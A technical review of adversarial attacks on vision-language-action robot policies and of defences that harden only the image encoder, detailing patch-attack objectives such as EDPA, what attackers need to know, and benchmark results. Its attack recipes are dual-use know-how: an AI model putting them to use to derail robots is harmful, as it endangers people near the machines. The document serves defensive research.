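# Hardening only the image encoder of vision-language-action robot policies against adversarial attack

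## The parts of a robot policy and where an attacker can reach them

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction such as "put the mug on the plate". Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. The resulting policy can still recognise much of what the original model could, but it also has an old weakness of image networks. Anyone who can compute how the network responds to each pixel can also compute a small change to the image that makes the output wrong, which for a robot means a wrong movement.

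Encoder-only hardening is one proposed remedy. It changes only the weights of the image encoder, the part of the policy that turns a picture into lists of numbers. It is appealing mainly because the encoder is small, with roughly a tenth of the parameters in the policies described below. How much it can fix depends on how the policy processes a picture between the camera and the motors.

### One control step

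*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides a VLA policy into an image encoder, a language backbone and an action decoder. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes in detail the open-source policy of the same name, which has the simplest version of this design.

The policy takes in one camera image at 224 by 224 pixels. Two vision networks process the image in parallel. SigLIP provides information about what things are, and DINOv2 provides finer spatial detail. Each network produces 256 feature vectors, one per image region, and the policy concatenates the two vectors for each region. A small network called the projector then maps each combined vector into the language model's input space, so the model can process image regions the same way it processes words. The language model, Llama 2, is the policy's backbone. It takes the 256 projected vectors together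 with the instruction and outputs seven tokens, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation, and one for opening or closing it.

These tokens represent numbers. OpenVLA divides the range of each action dimension, between the 1st and 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 equal bins, which replace the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. The robot carries out the movement, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a consumer graphics card. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes the model as using only the current image at each step, with no history. A patch that stays in view therefore corrupts each new step, while errors from earlier steps move the arm into positions that the demonstrations may never have covered.

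*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) keeps the middle of OpenVLA but changes its inputs and outputs. The resulting policy, OpenVLA-OFT, can add a camera on the robot's wrist. The wrist image goes through the same encoder as the main image and doubles the number of image slots from 256 to 512. Joint angles and gripper state enter through a separate small network as one more slot. At the output, a four-layer network replaces the vocabulary layer and predicts continuous numbers. In simulation, it predicts eight timesteps at once, and the robot executes all eight before the policy takes in a new image. With the wrist camera, an attacker has two views to deal with, but each corrupted observation affects eight movements.

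The third example, π0, comes from the company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, start from PaliGemma, a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters, and add an "action expert" of 300 million. The expert produces motion by flow matching. It begins with random noise in place of a plan and repeatedly nudges it in a direction that the network computes from the noisy plan $A^{\tau}$ and the observation $o$:

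$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Ten such nudges turn the noise into a sequence of 50 future actions. The encoder processes the images only once, and all ten nudges use that encoding. Black and colleagues give no separate parameter count for the encoder, but *PaliGemma* (2024) lists 400 million parameters for the encoder, SigLIP, and 2 billion for the language model.

| | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
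|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | SigLIP and DINOv2, 600M | the same, shared by all cameras | SigLIP, 400M |
| Language backbone | Llama 2, 7B | the same | Gemma, 2B |
| Action decoder | discrete tokens from the backbone's vocabulary | four-layer regression network | action expert, 300M, flow matching |
| Camera images | 1 | 1 or more; 2 in its best LIBERO setting | 2 or 3 |
| Robot-state input | no | yes | yes |
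| Actions per look | 1 | 8 in simulation | 50 |

Kim and colleagues put OpenVLA's total at 7.5 billion parameters, so its encoder makes up about 8% of the policy; in π0 the share is about 12%. (The OpenVLA paper also gives a figure of 7,188 million, but for a smaller variant that uses SigLIP alone.) The size argument has weakened a little since. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) reports that most recent policies build on vision-language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, and OpenVLA's parent model is the largest it lists.

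### Attacks through the camera

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong output. The attacker usually picks a loss that grows as the network's behaviour gets worse, computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels to increase the loss, and repeats.

A bounded pixel perturbation spreads small changes over the whole image, with no colour value changing by more than a fixed ε. With ε = 4/255, each value shifts by at most four steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person will hardly notice. To make these changes, the attacker has to edit the pixels that the camera sends. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* that an attacker in the physical world often cannot do this.

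An adversarial patch gets round this by giving up on invisibility. It replaces one region of the picture outright:

$$v' = (1-p)\odot v + p\odot\delta$$

where $v$ is the clean image, $\delta$ the pattern, ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel, and $p$ a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Inside the mask any colour will do, and the attacker can print the result and leave it on the table. A printed patch has to keep working as the camera moves, so attackers average their loss over random views during optimisation. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, for instance, rotated the patch by up to 30 degrees either way, shifted it by up to a tenth of the image and varied its size by 10%. An encoder that has learned to ignore faint noise everywhere has seen nothing of this kind, and there is no reason to assume that robustness to one carries over to the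 other.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the target model's weights and can compute exact gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the pattern on a different model and hopes it works on the target. Since anyone can download OpenVLA, white-box attacks are realistic against robots that run it as published. A company that fine-tunes its own private copy faces something closer to a transfer attack optimised on the public version.

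### Where an attack enters and where it aims

Besides the camera image, an attacker can tamper with the instruction and, in policies that take it as input, the robot state. Neither passes through the image encoder, so hardening the encoder does not protect them. The instruction reaches the backbone as text, and π0, for example, feeds joint angles into the action expert through a linear projection. An attacker can also tamper with the weights, by poisoning the training demonstrations or editing a checkpoint before others download it, to plant a behaviour that a trigger later activates. It is less clear whether hardening the encoder helps against this, because that depends on which part of the policy the tampering affects and whether the trigger is visible to the camera.

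Knowing the entry point does not settle what the attacker is optimising. Three patch attacks can all enter through the same lens and compute their loss at three different depths:

- At the encoder's output, in the attack of Xu and colleagues, the loss rewards features that differ from those of the clean image and that match the instruction differently. The attacker needs only the encoders' weights.
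- Inside the backbone, Zhang and colleagues include the attention weights that determine how much each image region contributes to the action, and reward a patch for drawing that attention to itself.
- At the end of the chain, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) maximises the discrepancy in the actions themselves.

The best argument for encoder-only hardening is that all three attacks have to pass through the encoder. The policy computes an action $A = f(E(v), t)$, where $v$ is the camera image, $E$ is the encoder, $t$ is the instruction and $f$ is everything downstream. If a hardened encoder returned exactly the same features for a patched image as for the clean one, $f$ would receive its normal input and no camera attack could work, wherever the attacker had computed the loss.

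Real encoders fall short of that, and some patches make it impossible, since a patch lying over the target object removes information outright. So some feature error $\Delta z$ remains, and the frozen parts determine how much of it reaches the motors. For a policy with continuous actions one can write

$$\|\Delta A\| \le L_f\,\|\Delta z\|$$

where $L_f$ is the largest factor by which the backbone and action decoder amplify a change in features. Hardening the encoder shrinks $\Delta z$ and does nothing to $L_f$. An attacker who aims at the encoder searches for a large $\Delta z$. An attacker who aims at the action searches for the particular $\Delta z$ that $f$ amplifies most, and that one may look negligible to a defence that only measures distance between features. A good result against encoder-level attacks is therefore weak evidence about action-level ones.

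### Adversarial training and its price

The standard way to make a network resist such attacks is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(v,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} \mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(v+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the action the demonstrator took, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For patches, the patched image $v'$ replaces $v+\delta$. The inner maximisation finds the change that increases the current network's loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Training must then repeat the search, because the previous change was found for the old weights.

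In practice, the trainer solves the inner problem only approximately, by taking some number of gradient steps. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through everything between the pixels and the loss. With ten inner steps, a training update takes about eleven of these forward and backward passes, where ordinary training takes one. This is manageable for a small image classifier, but when OpenVLA is trained with the loss at the action, every pass runs through 7.5 billion parameters. The model's ordinary training already took 14 days on 64 data-centre GPUs.

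Even when the backbone is frozen, gradients from the action must pass back through it to reach the pixels, so freezing alone does not remove this computation. The computation falls substantially only when the loss is measured at the encoder's output, because each inner step then involves just the encoder's 600 million parameters. Some encoder-only defences do this, while others keep a loss deeper in the policy and need more computation during training.

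### Two ways to harden the encoder

In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write a policy as a pair $(\theta, \psi)$, where $\theta$ is the encoder's weights and $\psi$ is all the others. Hardening only the encoder gives $(\theta^R, \psi)$. Researchers don't always draw the boundary of the encoder in the same place. Xu and colleagues count the projector as part of the encoder in their notation, whereas OpenVLA's developers list it separately.

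One way to obtain $\theta^R$ is swapping. Someone trains a robust encoder elsewhere, on ordinary images, and puts it in the place of the original. The other way is fine-tuning, which starts from the policy's own encoder and trains it on attacked images. In the version of Xu and colleagues, a frozen copy of the original encoder, $E_0$, supplies the targets. With $d$ standing for some measure of distance between features, the objective has roughly the form

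$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_v\big[\,d(E_\theta(v'), E_0(v)) + d(E_\theta(v), E_0(v))\,\big]$$

The first term pulls the features of a patched image towards those of the clean one, and the second keeps the features of clean images close to their original values. Neither term uses robot actions. The architecture stays the same, and the finished policy runs as fast as before.

One robust encoder could be swapped into many models, but each model's backbone was trained on the features of its old encoder. How much this matters depends on how far robot training has moved the old encoder from its public starting point. Li and colleagues describe the encoder as typically frozen or only lightly adjusted during robot training, but OpenVLA's developers got better results when they trained it. On a real arm, a variant of their policy reached 69.7% success when they fine-tuned all its weights for a new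 set of tasks and 47.0% when they froze the vision encoder. Each average rests on only 33 trials, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that the encoder picks up spatial detail during robot training that a generic robust replacement would lack. Fine-tuning the existing encoder for robustness starts with this detail in place, but the defender may have to repeat the work for every policy.

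### LIBERO and the share of lost success recovered

Much of the evidence on these defences comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a Franka Panda arm manipulates objects. Researchers commonly use four of its suites, each with ten tasks and 500 demonstrations. Spatial varies the layout of the scene, Object varies the objects, Goal varies what the robot must achieve, and Long has tasks that need longer sequences of movements. Kim and colleagues fine-tune a separate policy for each suite and test it 50 times on each task. Without an attack, OpenVLA averaged 76.5% success over the four suites, π0 94.2% and OpenVLA-OFT 97.1%. With 500 attempts per suite, the standard error from sampling alone is about 2 percentage points when success is near 50%, so small differences between defences are weak evidence that one is better.

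Testing a defence also requires deciding what the attacker knows about it. In a fixed attack, the attacker optimises against the original policy and then tries the result on the hardened one. This is in effect a transfer attack, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the hardened policy's gains against it may partly reflect the mismatch between the two models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises again, this time against the hardened weights. Zhang and colleagues gave both attacks the same budget of 50,000 steps. For a policy whose hardened weights are public, the adaptive result is the relevant one.

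Raw success rates are hard to compare across policies that start from different levels, so it is useful to ask what share of the lost success a defence recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{defended under attack} - \text{undefended under attack}}{\text{undefended clean} - \text{undefended under attack}}$$

Zhang and colleagues attacked OpenVLA-OFT on the Goal suite with patches in both camera views, which cut its success rate from 97.2% to 22.2%. With a fine-tuned encoder, the success rate under the fixed attack was 96.2%. Fine-tuning therefore recovered 98.7% of the loss, calculated as (96.2 − 22.2) / (97.2 − 22.2).

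Under the adaptive attack, the same encoder reached 85.4% success, and the share recovered fell to 84.3%. This share is unstable when an attack does little damage, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also leaves out any drop in success that the defence causes when there is no attack, which here was 0.8 points.

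## Robust CLIP encoders swapped into vision-language models

The idea of hardening only the encoder comes from models that describe pictures, particularly CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. One network encodes images and the other encodes text, and training pulls each image's vector towards its caption's vector. CLIP can classify images without further training. A user encodes sentences such as "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a dog", then picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's.

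Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo attach a language model (Vicuna and MPT, respectively) to CLIP's image encoder. Both keep the encoder frozen, and both share its weaknesses. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered photographs to break OpenFlamingo's captions, then gave the same photographs to LLaVA. The attack had never involved LLaVA's language model, yet LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 to 25.5 on CIDEr, which measures how well a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote and can exceed 100. One repaired encoder could therefore protect all the models that share it, provided that their language models can still use its output.

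### From class labels to preserved embeddings

Mao and colleagues produced an early robust version of CLIP in 2023 with a method called TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. It treats CLIP as a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The text encoder supplies one fixed vector $u_k$ for each class name. For an image $v$ with label $y$ and a perturbation $\delta$, the loss is

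$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(E_\theta(v+\delta),\,u_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(E_\theta(v+\delta),\,u_k)}}$$

Mao and colleagues use this loss for adversarial training of the image encoder, $E_\theta$.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems with using this encoder elsewhere. First, TeCoA's loss protects only the distinctions between ImageNet's class names, so training can distort the rest of the embedding space. On a dataset of car models, TeCoA training at a radius of 4/255 cut accuracy on clean images from 77.9% to 37.9%. Second, the loss uses cosine similarity, which depends on a vector's direction but not its length. If training made an image's vector ten times longer, the loss would stay the same, but LLaVA uses the vector at its full length and would receive a very different input.

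Their alternative is FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), and its loss follows from what the language model needs. That model learned to work with the features of the original encoder, $E_0$. The right output for an attacked image is therefore whatever $E_0$ gives for the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\theta, v) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \|E_\theta(v+\delta) - E_0(v)\|_2^2$$

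The loss uses no labels and no text. It also has no separate term for clean images, because it doesn't need one. Leaving the image alone ($\delta = 0$) is one of the changes that the maximum covers, so

$$\|E_\theta(v) - E_0(v)\|_2^2 \;\le\; L_{\text{FARE}}(\theta, v)$$

and any training that lowers the loss also limits how far the clean features can move. Xu and colleagues later used a similar loss to fine-tune OpenVLA's own encoder.

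In practice the loss does not reach zero. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the squared distance from the original clean embedding on 500 ImageNet images. Under an attack of 4/255, the distance was 903.8 for ordinary CLIP, 335.0 for TeCoA and 81.9 for FARE. With no attack, it was 292.7 for TeCoA and 47.6 for FARE. Even on clean images, then, a language model with a FARE encoder receives features slightly different from those it was trained on, though the difference is much smaller than with TeCoA.

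The inequality above covers only the class token, a single vector that summarises the whole image, because Schlarmann and colleagues compute their loss only on that token. They tried including all the vectors, but this took more memory and did not improve the results. LLaVA uses the feature vectors of all the image regions, taken from the encoder's second-last layer, and the inequality does not directly cover these. This mismatch seems to have done little harm to captions.

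### What the swap achieved in 2024

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet for two epochs, using ten gradient steps to find each adversarial image. They trained one version at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and another at 4/255, and trained TeCoA encoders the same way for comparison. Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They then put each encoder into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without changing any other weights.

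For each combination of encoder and language model, the attack used gradients through the whole defended model to try to make its answers wrong. Images that withstood this were attacked again at higher numerical precision. This demanding, adaptive attack measured its loss at the language model's output, whereas the defence had been trained only at the encoder's output. The table gives the clean score of LLaVA with 7 billion parameters, followed by its score under an attack of 4/255. TextVQA contains questions about writing in the picture, and VQAv2 contains general questions.

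| Encoder in LLaVA-7B | COCO captions | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 / 3.1 | 37.1 / 0.0 | 74.5 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 / 35.3 | 20.7 / 9.3 | 63.2 / 31.7 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 / 31.0 | 31.9 / 9.1 | 71.7 / 23.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 / 40.9 | 27.6 / 10.9 | 68.3 / 30.5 |

The stronger FARE encoder recovered 34% of the caption score that LLaVA lost to attack and 28% of what OpenFlamingo lost. Changing this one component helped, but most of the damage remained. On clean images, LLaVA with the FARE encoder lost 11% of its caption score and 8% of its VQAv2 accuracy, but 26% of its accuracy on TextVQA, where the answer often depends on a few small letters.

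The encoder did much better against a fixed attack. When Schlarmann and colleagues reused the images they had optimised against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, LLaVA with FARE scored 105.3, a recovery of about 91%. Nearly all the difference between 91% and 34% comes from letting the attacker optimise against the new encoder.

Robustness also depends on the attacker's goal. In another test, the attacker tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. The attack succeeded on all 150 images with ordinary CLIP and on none with the stronger FARE encoder, even after 10,000 steps per image. Forcing a specific output is much harder than causing any wrong output, and an attacker who wants a robot to drop a cup only needs to cause a wrong output.

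### Sim-CLIP and the trouble with comparing scores

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, kept most of this set-up and changed the loss. They pass the clean image and the attacked image through the same encoder, which gives two vectors $R_c$ and $R_p$, and train the encoder to make them point the same way:

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(R_p, \text{sg}(R_c)) + \cos(R_c, \text{sg}(R_p))\big]$$

The term sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the vector as a constant. Without stop-gradient, the encoder can reach the lowest possible loss by returning the same vector for every image. FARE avoids this problem because its target comes from a frozen encoder.

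Hossain and Imteaj argue that squared distance is a poor measure in spaces with many dimensions and that it favours similarity between pixels over similarity in meaning. The second objection seems misplaced, since FARE compares embeddings and never compares pixels. Their own loss gives up two things that FARE was built to provide. It is blind to the length of the vectors, like TeCoA's, and it has no term that ties the new encoder to the old one. The only things that keep the features near their original values are the starting weights and a short training run with a low learning rate. (When they write out FARE's loss, they use the same encoder for both images, which leaves out the frozen copy.)

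Sim-CLIP nevertheless came out ahead in their experiments. Under a 4/255 attack, LLaVA scored 90.3 on COCO with Sim-CLIP and 83.5 with FARE. But Schlarmann and colleagues had measured only 40.9 for FARE, with the same language model and at the same radius. A table in the supplement to a later paper, Hossain and Imteaj, in *SLADE*, which they presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, has similarly high scores. These are the published COCO results for FARE encoders trained at 4/255:

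| Reported by | Model | Ordinary CLIP, clean / attacked | FARE, clean / attacked | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | LLaVA-7B | 115.5 / 3.1 | 102.4 / 40.9 | 34% |
| Hossain and Imteaj, *Sim-CLIP* | LLaVA-7B | 121.9 / 13.5 | 119.4 / 83.5 | 65% |
| Hossain and Imteaj, *SLADE* | LLaVA-13B | 125.9 / 17.5 | 124.4 / 90.5 | 67% |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | OpenFlamingo | 79.7 / 1.1 | 74.1 / 22.8 | 28% |
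| Hossain and Imteaj, *Sim-CLIP* | OpenFlamingo | 80.5 / 5.6 | 81.4 / 56.1 | 67% |

A weaker attack is the most likely reason for much of the difference. When Schlarmann and colleagues tested OpenFlamingo with a FARE encoder, an older, simpler attack left a score of 55.6 and their own left 21.7. With ordinary CLIP, both attacks reduced the score to almost nothing (2.9 and 1.1), so success against the undefended model is little evidence of an attack's strength. But attack strength can't be the whole explanation, because the clean scores differ too. Schlarmann and colleagues found that FARE lowered LLaVA-13B's clean score from 119.1 to 101.4, whereas the score is almost unchanged in the SLADE table.

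The 67% recovery is therefore a poor guide to what the swap achieves. The 34% figure comes from the stronger documented attack, and an even stronger one might lower it further.

### What later work changed

SLADE adds a term to the loss that aligns the clean and attacked features of local image regions, alongside the term that does this for the whole image. Hossain and Imteaj got their best caption scores with a weight of 0.6 on the local term, and lower scores with either term alone. On LLaVA-13B under attack, SLADE's encoder scored 96.3 and FARE's scored 90.5. The local term is interesting for robotics because it constrains features that FARE's summary vector leaves out.

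*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trains CLIP's image encoder using the answers of a small language model with 450 million parameters. The language model is attached to the encoder and describes both a clean image and its attacked version. Training adjusts only the encoder, making the good description more likely for the clean image and the misleading one less likely for the attacked image. A further term makes the good description more likely for the attacked image as well. The researchers then move the encoder into LLaVA-7B, whose language model was not used in training.

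For encoders trained at 2/255, AdPO scored 47.6 on COCO under a 4/255 attack and FARE scored 31.0, recovering 40% and 25% of the score lost to the attack. On clean images, AdPO scored 115.3 on COCO, compared with 115.5 for the original encoder, and on TextVQA it lost 1.6 points while FARE lost 5.2. The FARE figures match those of Schlarmann and colleagues, and the attack is close to theirs, but Liu and colleagues do not mention the final round at higher precision, so the comparison may slightly favor AdPO. Still, it suggests that part of FARE's drop in clean performance comes from its training loss and is not inherent to robustness.

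The AdPO encoder failed most easily when the attacker's target sentence was close to the truth, for instance when a woman holding a white frisbee became a woman holding a white plate. A caption with that mistake is still mostly right, but a robot told to pick up the plate would reach for the frisbee.

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains CLIP from scratch on adversarially attacked web images, rather than lightly fine-tuning an existing encoder. It also includes attacks when training LLaVA to follow instructions, so the full method changes more than the encoder. It therefore loses an attraction of the encoder swap, which is that it takes little computation.

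*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines where in the encoder the robustness is located by replacing the layers of ordinary CLIP, one after another, with those of a FARE encoder. On one image-classification dataset, replacing the first layer alone raised accuracy under a 4/255 attack from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing later layers added little.

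The first layer had turned into something like a blur filter, which passes broad shapes and weakens fine detail. The output of the first attention block barely depended on the picture. Its output for a random photograph had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its output for a plain white image, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

The paper's method, R-Adapt, imitates both effects and leaves all of CLIP's weights frozen. It blurs the input slightly and mixes a fixed matrix into the output of the first attention block. In one version, this matrix is optimised on 2,000 images, whereas FARE uses 1.28 million. This version's average accuracy over 16 datasets was 67.0% on clean images and 57.2% under attack, compared with 56.2% and 52.8% for FARE.

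The figures under attack warrant some caution because FARE lost only about 3 points at 4/255 in these tests, while Schlarmann and colleagues measured a 29-point loss at the same radius on 13 datasets that largely overlap with these. The results on which layers matter for robustness come from the same evaluation, so a stronger attack might show that the deeper layers matter more than they appear to.

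### Would the swap work in a robot?

No one appears to have published an experiment that puts a FARE-type encoder into a VLA policy, although an obscure one may exist. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang and colleagues list defences proposed for these policies, including VLA-Guard, StableVLA and CertVLA, and describe them as mostly optimising the policy they protect. What follows about robots is therefore an inference from results on image captioning and question answering.

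Most available robust encoders are versions of CLIP, which neither OpenVLA nor π0 uses, so defending these policies this way would first require making robust versions of SigLIP and DINOv2. FARE's loss could be used for this because it needs no text encoder, and there is some evidence that the recipe works outside CLIP. Liu and colleagues applied it to the encoders of two newer vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, which then scored about 61 on COCO under attack. They don't report how the undefended versions scored under attack, so it is unknown how much of the lost performance the defense recovered.

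Patches are a bigger worry because these encoders protect less as the changes to the image grow. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a FARE encoder trained at 2/255 scored 31.0 on COCO under attacks of 4/255, 25.2 at 8/255 and 8.2 at 16/255. A patch can change a pixel by up to 255/255. If the robustness comes largely from blurring away fine noise, as Nie and colleagues argue, then a patch made of large, strongly coloured shapes should pass through the first layer almost unchanged. The insensitivity of the first attention block might reduce the damage, but only an experiment with patches could settle the question.

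Robot control also needs spatial detail that captioning does not. The caption "a cup on a table" stays correct if the encoder's features place the cup three centimetres too far to the left, but a gripper that closes there misses the cup. FARE's usual loss does not constrain the region vectors, and the large drop on TextVQA shows that fine detail suffers even without an attack.

Simple recognition also gets worse. When Schlarmann and colleagues asked LLaVA whether an object was in the picture, its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) fell from 84.5 with ordinary CLIP to 76.3 with the stronger FARE encoder. A policy that takes a new image several times a second may correct small random errors, but it would have no way to detect an error that is the same in every image.

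Caption scores also don't translate directly into task success rates. CIDEr gives partial credit for a caption that is half right, whereas LIBERO scores each task as a success or failure after a long series of movements. Recovering a third of the caption score could mean recovering almost no tasks or many, depending on how much feature error the policy tolerates.

The last difficulty concerns the embedding-preservation argument itself. In LLaVA and OpenFlamingo the encoder stayed frozen, so the public CLIP encoder was exactly the one that the language model had learned from. Robot training often changes the encoder. Let $E_{\text{pub}}$ be the public encoder, $E_\pi$ the version inside the trained policy, and $E_R$ a robust replacement made from the public one. The error that reaches the backbone then has two parts:

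$$\|E_R(v+\delta) - E_\pi(v)\| \;\le\; \|E_R(v+\delta) - E_{\text{pub}}(v)\| + \|E_{\text{pub}}(v) - E_\pi(v)\|$$

FARE training reduces the first part. The second part is whatever the encoder learned from the robot demonstrations, which robust training on ImageNet cannot reduce. If a policy's encoder stayed frozen, the second part is zero and a swap would be a fair test of the idea. OpenVLA performed better when its encoder was trained, so its second part could be large enough to break the policy even without an attack.

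For vision-language models that also train their encoders, Schlarmann and colleagues suggest avoiding this by applying FARE after the whole model is trained. The frozen target is then the model's own encoder, and the second part disappears. In a robot policy, this would mean using $E_\pi$ as the target, which amounts to fine-tuning the policy's own encoder instead of swapping in another.

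## Fine-tuning OpenVLA's encoder against adversarial patches

In October 2025, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA's image encoder on images containing adversarial patches, starting from the encoder as it was after robot training. They made the patches with their own attack, the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). Later papers call the defence EDPA-AF, where AF stands for adversarial fine-tuning.

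### How EDPA builds a patch

EDPA searches for a single pattern that works on every image in a dataset. In the main experiments, the pattern is a square of 50 by 50 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, or about 5% of the area. OpenVLA's 256 image regions are each 14 pixels wide, so the square overlaps at most 25 of them. It also changes the feature vectors of the regions it doesn't cover, because the encoder's layers mix information between regions. EDPA rewards changes in all 256 vectors.

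It does this with two losses. Let $z_i$ be the feature vector of region $i$ in the clean image, $z'_i$ the vector of the same region in the patched image, and $N$ the number of regions. The first loss, which Xu and colleagues call the patch contrastive loss, is

$$L_{\text{feat}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\cos(z_i,\,z'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(z_i,\,z'_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The fraction is close to 1 when the patched vector of a region is clearly the best match for its own clean vector. The attacker raises the loss, which destroys that match. If all 256 patched vectors were equally similar to $z_i$, the loss for region $i$ would be log 256, or about 5.5. It can go higher still if $z'_i$ becomes a worse match than the vectors of other regions.

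The second loss concerns the instruction. With $w_j$ as the vector of the $j$-th of $M$ word tokens, it is

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \big|\cos(z_i, w_j) - \cos(z'_i, w_j)\big|$$

This loss grows when the patch raises or lowers the similarity between an image region and a word, such as the region that shows a mug and the word "mug", relative to the clean image. Xu and colleagues did not want to rely on it alone, because some VLA policies make poor use of the match between image and words.

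The full objective rescales each loss by its running average, then weights the first by 0.8 and the second by 0.2. The weighting hardly matters on OpenVLA, where all five that Xu and colleagues tried, including each loss on its own, produced effective patches. On π0, giving the first loss more weight made the attack stronger. The search starts from random colours and takes up to 50,000 steps of size 2/255, each on 16 images.

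Both losses are computed before the language model's backbone runs, so the attacker needs no gradients from the backbone and no knowledge of the robot arm. The attacker does need the image encoder, the language model's table of word vectors, and the projector, which puts image vectors in the same space as word vectors so that the two can be compared. UADA and UPA, the two action-level attacks from *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, require the weights of the whole policy. Even so, OpenVLA failed slightly more often with an EDPA patch in view (100% of LIBERO tasks) than with a UADA or UPA patch (97.4% each).

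An attack on the encoder also changes attention in OpenVLA's backbone. Xu and colleagues plotted how strongly words of the instruction attend to each part of the image there. On clean images, attention fell on the arm and other salient objects, and a patch of random noise changed this little. With an EDPA patch in the corner, attention moved to the patch in both the first and the last layer, although the attacker had not used attention to make the patch. The maps cover only a few sampled words, so they illustrate the effect but do not measure how common it is.

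### Milder effects on OpenVLA-OFT and π0

OpenVLA was the easiest of three targets. The table gives failure rates in per cent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. "Base model" means that the attacker optimised the patch on the policy as it was before fine-tuning for LIBERO.

| What the camera sees | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.3 | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| Random noise patch | 46.7 | 14.3 | 19.4 |
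| EDPA patch from the base model | 75.1 | 29.8 | 23.9 |
| EDPA patch from the attacked policy | 100.0 | 64.8 | 46.1 |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 both use a main camera and a wrist camera. Xu and colleagues think the extra view helps, and Zhang and colleagues later tested the cameras separately in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 88.8% with a patch in the main view alone, 61.4% with one in the wrist view alone, and 22.2% with patches in both. Either camera can therefore partly make up for the other when only one view is attacked.

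Xu and colleagues also suggest, more specifically, that the encoder has overfitted to the robot arm, which is visible in nearly every third-person training image. Their optimised patches look a little like robot arms, particularly those for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. π0's pretraining included wrist images, which might have reduced the problem. But the only evidence is this resemblance and a ranking of three policies that differ in many other ways, such as their encoders and action decoders. Training the same policy with and without wrist images would be a much better test.

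Part of the milder effect may also come from a limitation of the attack. Xu and colleagues could not work out how a single physical patch would appear in both cameras at once, so they used a separate patch for each view, which they acknowledge may have weakened EDPA. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang and colleagues report that their patch attack, AGSD, made OpenVLA-OFT fail 93.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the suite, and π0 48.8% to 80.2%. So OpenVLA-OFT's 64.8% failure rate reflects the limits of EDPA more than resistance to patches.

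The base-model row matters for a company that keeps its fine-tuned weights private. Patches from the public base model still seriously degraded OpenVLA's performance, but on π0 they raised the failure rate only 4.5 points more than random noise did. Knowing the training data matters less, since patches that Xu and colleagues optimised on Spatial images also made OpenVLA fail every task in the other three suites.

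### Fine-tuning on the attack's own patches

EDPA-AF runs the attack and the defence side by side. The trainer starts with a patch of random colours and a frozen copy of the original encoder, $E_0$. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of robot images with their instructions.
2. Update the patch by one step of the EDPA attack and paste it into the images.
3. Update the encoder so that its features for both the clean and the patched images move towards the features that $E_0$ gives for the clean images.

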